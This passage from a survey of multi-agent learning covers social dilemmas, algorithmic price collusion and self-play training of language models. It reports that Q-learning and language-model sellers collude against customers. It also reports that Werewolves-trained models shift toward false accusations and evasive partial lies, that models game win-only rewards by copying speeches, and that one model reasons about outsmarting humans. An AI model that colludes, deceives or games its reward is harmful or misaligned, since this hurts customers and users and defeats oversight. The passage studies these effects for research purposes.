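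An opponent with strange habits can only lose by them. Now suppose instead that the two players share the same reward, and that $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is the best possible pair of policies, with value $v$. For every other policy that the partner might follow,

$$J(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \le v$$

In cooperative games, by contrast, an agent that plays perfectly with copies of itself can only score the same or worse with a partner that has different habits, and nothing limits how much worse. For example, two drivers who learned to keep to different sides of the road could each drive safely among copies of themselves but crash when they meet.

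KataGo loses for a different reason, which is that the first inequality holds only at equilibrium and KataGo's policy is not an equilibrium policy. In principle, more varied training could remove its weaknesses, and each weakness that an opponent finds provides a signal for improvement. In a cooperative game, two agents that share a private code get no such signal, because the code already earns them the maximum score. They need information from outside their own games, such as recordings of human play, a list of symmetries, or partners trained to behave differently.

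DORA's two results fit this account. Trained without human games, it was superhuman against one opponent but no better than average among six that played like people. The full game is also much larger, which could be part of the explanation, but DORA won by a wide margin when its own copies filled the board, which suggests that it had learned that game well. The number of players isn't enough to explain the difference either. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* contrasts Diplomacy with six-player poker, where self-play produced superhuman agents. Poker players rarely need help from one another, while Diplomacy players have to work out who will support them from a few moves, without talking.

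## Learning agents in social dilemmas and markets

Players share a single reward in Hanabi and have opposite rewards in Go. Most dealings between people fall between these extremes. For example, two shops that sell similar goods compete for the same customers, but both would earn more if neither cut its prices. If learning agents set the prices, they may compete or cooperate, and cooperation hurts customers by keeping prices high.

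### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built two games at DeepMind to study when learning agents cooperate. In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns one point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and a rival hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

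Each agent learned with its own DQN and, unlike a LOLA agent, ignored how its behaviour would affect the other's learning. The team varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful, since one agent couldn't pick them all.

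The team then took agents from the peaceful and the aggressive settings, matched them in every combination, and recorded their average rewards. Let $R$ be the reward when both agents cooperate and $P$ the reward when both defect, which here means firing often. If only one defects, the defector receives $T$ and the cooperator $S$. The game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

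Under these conditions, both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each has a reason to defect. The reason is greed if $T > R$ and fear if $P > S$. Leibo and colleagues call a game of many steps a *sequential social dilemma* if the policies that agents learn in it produce rewards that meet these conditions. Most versions of Gathering that met this definition were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both greed and fear apply. Fear applies because a peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

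*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that whether more capable agents were more aggressive depended on the game. In one game, agents with larger neural networks fired more often at every level of scarcity. In the other, Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Two wolves chase prey in this game, and both earn more if they are close together at the moment of capture.

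The researchers explain both results by the larger network's greater ability to learn difficult behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. This explanation fits the evidence, but two games and very small networks (two layers of 32 units by default) are a weak basis for a general rule. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more in Gathering, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

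### High prices as a prisoner's dilemma

In a market, sellers cooperate by keeping prices high. Economists began to discuss whether pricing algorithms might learn to do this around 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). The best-known experiment is Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. The quantity that seller $i$ sells is

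$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1 - p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a_2 - p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where $p_i$ is the seller's price, $a_i$ the quality of its product, and $a_0$ the appeal of buying neither. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper product. Each item costs the seller $c_i$, so its profit is $(p_i - c_i)\,q_i$. In the main version of the market, $c_i = 1$, $a_i = 2$, $a_0 = 0$ and $\mu = 0.25$.

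The *competitive price*, about 1.47 with these numbers, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The *monopoly price*, about 1.92, earns the two sellers the most in total. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, the formula would give the following profits per period.

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Seller charges 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

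This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the lower price is defecting. If the market continues for many periods, the sellers can escape the dilemma much as tit-for-tat players do, by answering a price cut with their own.

To measure how far the sellers got, Calvano and colleagues compared their average profit $\bar\pi$ with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

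Suppose a seller would earn 100 at competitive prices and 150 at monopoly prices, and actually earns 140. Its profit gain is $(140-100)/(150-100) = 0.8$, so it has captured 80% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion.

### What the sellers learned

Both sellers used Q-learning in its original form, with a table of values in place of DQN's neural network. Each could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. A seller based its choice only on the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations with 15 prices to evaluate in each, so each seller's table had 3,375 entries. The sellers chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no information about demand and could not communicate. The team ended a session once both sellers' highest-valued price in every situation had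 stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the combination they studied most closely it was 85%, which in this market means each seller earned about 44% more than at competitive prices. The researchers had not instructed the sellers to collude and had rewarded them only for their own profit.

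High prices alone don't prove collusion. Economists usually reserve the word for strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers' learned strategies had settled, forced one seller to lower its price for a single period, and then let both continue with those strategies.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too in the next period. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. Both then raised their prices gradually and usually reached the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

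After a small forced price cut, both sellers went below the reduced price before raising their prices again. A simple drift back to their usual prices would not explain this further drop, so it is good evidence of punishment. The pattern resembles a "stick-and-carrot" strategy that the economist Dilip Abreu described in 1986, so the algorithms had rediscovered a known type of strategy.

The researchers also tested sellers that could not collude in this way. Sellers with no memory can't punish a price cut, and sellers that care only about the current period have no reason to fear punishment. Both kinds settled close to competitive prices, as theory predicts.

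The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early laboratory experiments with people had often found unspoken collusion between two sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four or more. Some later experiments found that three or four people could coordinate about as well as the algorithms. The experiment by Calvano and colleagues shows that learning agents can reach profits well above the competitive level without being instructed to. It did not test people in the same market, so it doesn't show that the algorithms were better at collusion than human sellers.

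### Punishment or poor learning?

A Q-learning seller updates only the value of the price it just charged. Suppose it tries a low price when its rival happens to try an even lower one. It earns little profit, so it records a low value for that price, and once it rarely experiments, it may not try the price again. Two sellers can get stuck at high prices this way because neither has learned that undercutting the other would increase its profit.

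According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that sellers that learn only from the prices they charge can keep prices close to the monopoly level, while sellers that also work out what other prices would have earned end up pricing competitively. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the algorithms explore differently. They maintained that sellers that experiment at random, as theirs did in 2020, learn genuinely collusive strategies.

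The same group later acknowledged part of the problem in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). The paper notes that learning algorithms sometimes arrive at high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible, and examines how the amount and type of exploration affect this.

Checks in the 2020 experiment give strong evidence that the sellers had not simply overlooked a profitable price cut. In about half of the sessions at the main settings, each seller's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, given the prices they actually charged. On average, a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response. If the sellers had missed a profitable price cut, this figure should have been much larger.

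Customers pay the same high prices whether or not the word "collusion" fits. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that the harm comes from the prices, whatever strategy or learning method produced them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise even when neither algorithm threatens to punish the other. A regulator who looked only for punishment could miss such cases. *Learning to Charge More* adds that under current law, even unspoken coordination is generally legal as long as the sellers do not communicate.

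### From simulations to real markets

At settings in the middle of the range, the sellers had to learn for an average of 850,000 periods before they settled, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel object that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. With the sellers' discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth only 0.6% of the same profit today, so a firm that discounted at this rate would not wait hundreds of thousands of periods for higher prices.

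Calvano and colleagues had themselves raised the issue of how long learning takes. They found that profits began to rise well before learning ended, and they suggested that firms could train their algorithms in simulations before using them. AlphaGo had similarly finished its self-play before it played a professional.

But pricing, unlike Go, depends on coordination. When the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners from other sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Like the Hanabi agents with their private codes, each pair had learned to coordinate in its own way. The new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so training in advance would still help somewhat.

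The choice of algorithm matters too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough showed no collusion. It also cites a study in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained policies to a different market. However, Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) found that Q-learning sellers that take turns setting prices can also learn to collude. When he allowed more possible prices, the sellers increasingly settled into price cycles, but average prices stayed above the competitive level.

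*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing. However, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell pricing software to online merchants said their algorithms were self-learning. The simulations therefore show what can happen, but finding out whether it does happen requires market data.

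### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority. Around 2017, pricing software that its vendors described as artificial intelligence became widely available to the stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study what happened after the software became available.

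The records don't show which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the team, list the four signs that they looked for:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how fast it responded to competitors;
- how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil;
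- how it reacted to local weather.

For each sign, they found the week with the clearest break in the station's behaviour. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Directly comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with a good manager might both buy new software and earn more. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would adopt it. A decision at headquarters is unlikely to depend on one station's manager, so the part of adoption that it explains should not reflect differences between managers.

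By this method, adoption raised a station's *margin*, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15% on average, but the effect varied widely between markets. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted, by almost 40%. In the team's 2021 draft, margins in two-station areas did not change when only one station had adopted, and rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, when both had.

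The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have benefited stations without competitors. The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would make sense if the algorithms needed time to learn. Stations in these areas became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the team identified adopters partly by their faster response to competitors.

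The exact figures depend on how the researchers inferred adoption. The draft used three signs instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average rise in margins at 9%. The central result, that margins rose only where every competitor had adopted, appears in both versions.

The study cannot show which algorithm any station used, because the software companies publish little about their methods and the price records contain only the resulting prices. Two competing stations might have had separate algorithms that learned to avoid undercutting each other, as in the simulation. Or they might have bought the same product, whose supplier could coordinate prices using data from both. A hand-written rule that matches every price cut could also produce much the same pattern without any learning. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive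 behaviour by the companies involved.

### Language models as sellers

Since 2024, researchers have replaced the Q-learning sellers with language models. Fish and colleagues did this first, using GPT-4. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they ran the market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 periods. They prompted each model to maximise its long-run profit and gave it a record of recent periods.

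*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the models charged more than the competitive price although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the prompt's wording changed how far above that price they went. With one version, the models' written reasoning referred more often to maintaining prices and reacting to competitors, and with the other, to undercutting and trying new prices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which gave similar prompts to GPT-4o, labels them "collusive" and "competitive". The wording may therefore encourage one kind of behaviour even without an explicit instruction. The written reasoning is uncertain evidence, because a model's explanation of a choice may not reflect what led to it.

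The Q-learning sellers did badly with new partners, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in size did not prevent models from colluding. Sometimes the larger model held a high price and the smaller one followed, which made collusion stronger. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also reports that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

Studies agree less on whether simply instructing models not to collude helps. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling the models to avoid collusion lowered prices in most settings but made almost no difference in one where they had little data. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another experiment in which forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but a mechanism that enforced the ban did. An instruction's effect seems to depend on the model and the market, so a firm could not rely on one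 without testing it.

These sellers learn in a different sense from those of Calvano and colleagues, whose Q-learning sellers change their tables of values after every period and keep the changes. A language model in these experiments adapts only because its prompt contains a record of earlier prices and profits. Its weights stay the same, so the adaptation disappears without that record.

This difference helps explain why 300 periods were enough for GPT-4, while the Q-learning sellers needed hundreds of thousands. GPT-4 had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, presumably including much about prices, competition and cartels, so its behaviour may owe more to that training than to what it learned from its rival. The language-model experiments therefore weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to matter, but they are poorer evidence than the Q-learning simulations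 that agents can discover collusion by learning from one another.

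## Language models trained by self-play

The language models that set prices and those that wrote Digital Red Queen's warriors kept the same weights throughout. Researchers have also begun to train language models by self-play, which changes the weights. Whereas the builders of Cicero wanted a champion at one game, most of these researchers train a model on games, or on problems it sets itself, and then test whether it has become better at mathematics, science or programming.

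### What replaces the rules of a board game

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For reinforcement learning, researchers can treat a whole reply as one action, with the prompt as the observation and the model as the policy. The reply usually contains written reasoning followed by a move or an answer.

The rules of Go determine who has won, but most questions come with no such rule. The usual solution is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one. Training maximises

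$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(y = y^*)\,\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $y^*$ its correct answer and $y$ the model's answer. The last factor is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. People have to compile $D$, the collection of questions and answers, and self-play is an attempt to do without it. *LongZero* (2026) traces the idea back to AlphaGo Zero.

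In some systems, two players compete in a text-based game, and the game's program determines the winner. In others, a *proposer* writes problems for a *solver*, and the correct answers must come from a source other than people. The proposer receives no reward for a problem that the solver can never solve, so the two are not zero-sum opponents.

### SPIRAL: tic-tac-toe, poker and bargaining

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a miniature poker game called Kuhn poker, and a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. The model receives a reward only at the end of a game, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One network plays both sides, with its role assigned in the prompt, so every update changes the weights for both roles.

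The team used a policy-gradient method, so replies from games that went well become more likely. But tic-tac-toe favours whoever moves first, so even poor moves by the first player often end in a win. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a running average $b$ of the results for each game $G$ and each role $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\, b_{G,p} + 0.05\, R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the result of the latest game, and $A_{G,p}$, the *advantage*, sets the size and direction of the update. Suppose the average is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. If the first player wins, the averages move to 0.43 and −0.43, and the advantages are 0.57 and −0.57. If the second player wins, the averages move to 0.33 and −0.33, and the advantages are −1.33 and 1.33. An upset changes the model more than twice as much as the expected result does.

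When the team removed these averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The team used the averages to train five models, then tested them on six mathematics tests, a graduate-level science test and a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, it trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games won by "experts", which were copies of a larger language model. The table gives average scores in per cent, and the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

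| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Surprisingly, playing three small games improved the models' scores on mathematics tests. For the two Qwen3 models, however, imitation without reinforcement learning produced more than half of the gain. The gains were small for the last two models, which had already had further training before the experiment. The Llama model did better on two of the mathematics tests after imitation than after self-play.

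Liu and colleagues think the games teach general habits of reasoning. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer from games to mathematics, but both habits are common in human writing, and training may simply have made the model use them more often.

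Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won an average of 59.5% of its matches across six games, three of which were new to it. Its starting model won 18.7%. However, a model with ordinary instruction-following training won 57.6%, so self-play mostly raised the starting model to a level that conventional training also reaches.

### Games with hidden roles

In Werewolves, two werewolves hide among four villagers, and each day the players talk and then vote to execute someone. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learns from games like this when its reward depends on the result. The only other signal was a penalty for replies the game could not parse.

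The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two other hidden-role games, and kept three more games for testing. The model first learned to imitate 292 winning performances by stronger models. It then trained by reinforcement learning while playing one seat. Frozen copies of the model from the imitation stage filled its teammates' seats, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team. This main experiment is therefore not self-play, though they also tried self-play. The table gives win rates against Gemma.

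| Stage | Three training games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 reinforcement updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 reinforcement updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation hardly helped in the new games, but reinforcement learning raised the win rate. The 54.4% win rate is a favourable figure, though, because the team chose that point in training based on results in those games. When the team repeated the run, the win rate in the new games was 38.1% after 180 updates. Ten runs with half as many games per update ended at 45.8% on average, so a gain of about 6 percentage points over imitation is a safer estimate than 15.

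Against an unfamiliar model, Qwen3.8-27B, the players who had to find the hidden team won 57.2% of games, up from the 40.8% they won after imitation. The hidden players' win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen, so they had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular.

### Absolute Zero: problems that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model act as both proposer and solver. Its problems are about short Python programs. Each one involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. One of the model's own problems shows how a round works:

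1. The proposer writes a program and an input. This program keeps running totals of a list of numbers and looks for two totals whose difference equals a target. It returns the earlier of the two.
2. Python runs the program twice, to make sure that the result doesn't change. Here the output is 1. The system rejects programs that crash or that load certain risky packages.
3. The solver receives the program and the output 1, and has to find an input that produces it.
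4. The solver tries the list 1, 2 with target 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so this fails. After several more attempts it tries 2, −1, 1 with target 1. The totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last two differ by 1, so the program returns 1.
5. Python runs the program on this answer and confirms it. The answer differs from the proposer's input, but any input that gives the right output counts.

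A correct answer earns the solver 1 point, a wrong one costs 0.5, and an answer in the wrong format costs 1. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the problem several times and calculates its success rate $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if the solver succeeded in two of eight attempts, the proposer would earn 0.75. It would earn even more if the solver succeeded only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

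They report that their best 7-billion-weight model had a higher combined score in coding and mathematics than any earlier model of its kind, including some trained on tens of thousands of curated problems. The comparison changes when limited to models with the same starting point.

| Starting model | Training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-made | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
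| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-made | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated, coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 484,000 curated, mathematics and coding | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-made | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Curated | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

Self-made problems gave a higher average score than curated ones only when the starting model already specialised in code. Curated problems gave better averages for the other two starting models, and the best mathematics score for all three. The models compared also differed in training method and amount of data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the problems. Still, the coding specialist raised its mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1 by practising only on programs, which shows that a model can improve a great deal without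 curated problems.

The Llama version also produced some disturbing reasoning, including an aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Training rewarded only the format and the final answer, so nothing discouraged such passages. Zhao and colleagues cite them as a reason for continued human oversight.

### Wrong answers and repeated questions

Python can check a program but not a word problem. R-Zero, another system from 2025, sets questions in ordinary language and uses the solver's own answers as the standard. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe its method in detail. Two copies of one model take turns learning, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question $K$ times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which counts as correct. If $s$ is the share of answers that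 agree with the label, the Challenger earns

$$R = \min(s,\, 1 - s)$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Suppose the Solver answers a question ten times and gives 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. The label is 12, and the Challenger earns 0.5, the highest possible reward. If the correct answer is actually 15, the Solver then receives a reward for repeating its most common mistake. The questions that earn the Challenger most are those on which half of the Solver's answers disagree with the label, so the method seeks out questions where the vote is far from certain.

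Li and colleagues found another problem, which they call *diversity illusion*. R-Zero improved for about three rounds and then levelled off or fell back towards its starting performance. Its questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly required the same reasoning. They seemed to be getting more varied because R-Zero's penalty for repetition was falling. That penalty compares only wording within the current batch, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if the same equations solve both.

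R-Diverse stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares the reasoning behind the questions by having another language model first translate each one into a short program. The stored questions serve much the same purpose as a pool of past opponents in a game, and the Solver practises on some of them again.

Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds, and its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero averaged 49.1, SPIRAL 47.0 and Absolute Zero 46.4. Li and colleagues compared only self-play methods, so these scores don't show whether any of them beats training on human-written problems. R-Diverse still relies on majority votes for its labels, and more varied questions don't correct wrong labels.

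### Winning by copying

When the reward depends only on who wins, a model can also learn behaviour that its designers did not want. He and colleagues hoped to teach their model social intelligence, but early in reinforcement learning it learned to copy earlier speeches. After imitation training, 19% of its speeches nearly repeated an earlier one, and this rose to 52% after 120 updates before falling again. In one game of Werewolves, a villager said it was suspicious that two players were targeting Shirley, another villager. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech word for word. All four then voted out a werewolf and won.

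Copying is a simple and effective way to coordinate votes, but it does not produce convincing conversation. Another language model rated the players' believability, and its average rating fell from 6.5 to 5.5 out of 10 while copying was at its peak.

The hidden players also changed how they deceived others. Between the end of imitation and the 240th update, the share of their speeches containing a statement they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%, while the share accusing a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. A suspicion is harder to disprove from the public record of a game than a false statement about events.

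A similar change appeared outside the games, in simulated conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed. Language models supplied most of these labels. The researchers checked a small sample and found the labels for false accusations reliable, but did not run a full human evaluation.

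### SPADE: models that write their own environments

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), many of the researchers who built SPIRAL have one model write whole environments instead of single questions. The model first acts as designer, writing a Python program that sets up a task, responds to each action and gives the reward. It then acts as agent and tries to complete the task, often over many steps.

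The designer also writes a hint for each environment. The agent plays some attempts with the hint and others without it, and the difference between its average rewards is the environment's *regret*:

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e)$$

Here $e$ is the environment and $h$ is the hint. In one task about audio, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, which gives a regret of 0.35. Regret is low for impossible tasks, where the hint doesn't help, and for easy tasks, where the agent doesn't need it. In practice, regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the agent's win rate is close to a target range of 40% to 60%.

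The largest model had 30 billion weights. Its average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles were as follows.

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 |
| Fixed set that the starting model wrote in advance | 51.4 |
| RLVE, 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed set that GPT-5.5 wrote in advance | 53.0 |
| SPADE without its memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
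| SPADE without human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |

The comparison with RLVE is the most direct evidence in this line of work that a model's own training tasks can beat human-designed ones. RLVE is a strong baseline because its environments also become harder as the model improves. Both systems trained for 400 rounds, although SPADE did more work in each round, writing environments and playing them with hints. With models of 4 and 8 billion weights, SPADE led by less than 2 points, and RLVE did better on both competition mathematics tests. The advantage therefore depends on model size and subject.

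### The opponent or the extra training?

Any of these gains might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from a learning opponent or proposer. Liu and colleagues tested this for SPIRAL by replacing the opponent. Training against random moves caused the model to collapse. Training against either of two fixed language models helped at first, but performance levelled off below that of self-play, which suggests that the opponent matters.

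The fixed opponents also differed from the self-play opponents in strength. At the first measurement, the model lost every game to one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It therefore had few successes to learn from, whereas self-play always provided an even match. By late in training, it was winning 62.5% of its games against Gemini. SPIRAL interprets this as the model learning to exploit a fixed strategy, but general improvement would produce the same figure. A fixed opponent that matched the model's strength at each stage of training would be a better control.

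The experiment with social games had the opposite result. For the first 40 updates, self-play did as well as training against Gemma, although the model had never played against Gemma. At update 40, it won 42.8% of the new games. Around update 90, it collapsed and began to write until it reached the length limit, even after a restart. Runs in which the model played one seat against a fixed, stronger opponent did not collapse. The results show that self-play isn't always the better choice, but they don't contradict SPIRAL's, because these games have more players and hidden teams, and the model had first imitated winners.

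In one Absolute Zero experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, not the proposer. The average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on checkable problems, and training the proposer to choose them added little.

The equivalent test for SPADE is harder to interpret because the team removed designer training and memory at the same time. Without them, the average fell to 40.5, well below the starting model. The fixed set from GPT-5.5 also lacked a memory and came from a different designer. SPADE's comparisons support the combination of a learning designer, a memory and human documents, but they don't show how much the designer's learning contributed by itself.

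### What the models owe to human text

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, every model in these experiments was first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Absolute Zero's "zero data" label describes only the last stage of its training, which started with one example program that returned its input. Before that stage, the model could already write Python and follow instructions in English.

The results depend heavily on that earlier learning. Absolute Zero raised the score of a coding model with 3 billion weights by 5.7 points, one with 7 billion by 10.2 and one with 14 billion by 13.2. It added only 3.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. This would make sense if training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. He and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or only makes them use existing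 ones more often.

SPADE also needed human text during self-play. Its designer read samples from 15,000 mathematics and science documents as it wrote environments. Without them, the environments became far less varied, and the designer once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. AlphaGo Zero could get variety from the rules of Go and from its search, but a model that invents its own tasks has no fixed game to provide that variety.

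None of these experiments tested whether language models trained by self-play discover strategies that beat skilled human play. The reasoning tests contain questions whose answers people already know, and the games in the experiments by He and colleagues had no human players.

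## What this means for human control

Agents that learn from one another can find strategies that their designers did not want, such as the copied speeches in Werewolves. To keep control of such agents, people need to predict what strategies training will produce, specify which ones are acceptable, understand how the trained agent chooses its actions, and correct it when something goes wrong. People can have one of these abilities without the others; for example, they can easily switch off a chess program that nobody understands.

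### Predicting the strategy

The rules and the reward define success, but what an agent learns also depends on its opponents, which are products of the same training. If two agents each follow the gradient of their own expected return, their weights change as follows:

$$\theta^1_{t+1} = \theta^1_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t), \qquad \theta^2_{t+1} = \theta^2_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)$$

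The rules and the reward determine the functions $V^1$ and $V^2$. The weights after a million steps also depend on the starting weights, chance events during the games, and every opponent the agent faced. In general, the only way to find out what training will produce is to run it.

Game theory narrows the possibilities in two-player zero-sum games, where the rules determine how much each side can expect from equilibrium play. But finding an equilibrium strategy for Go is the problem that training is meant to solve. The theory narrows the possibilities less when players can gain by cooperating, because such games often have several equilibria.

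One completed training run can help predict the next. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared two chess runs and found that knowledge of human chess concepts developed in much the same way in both. But in laser tag, agents from separate runs learned incompatible habits. Separate chess runs probably learn similar ideas because some ideas work better than others, whereas many team conventions work equally well.

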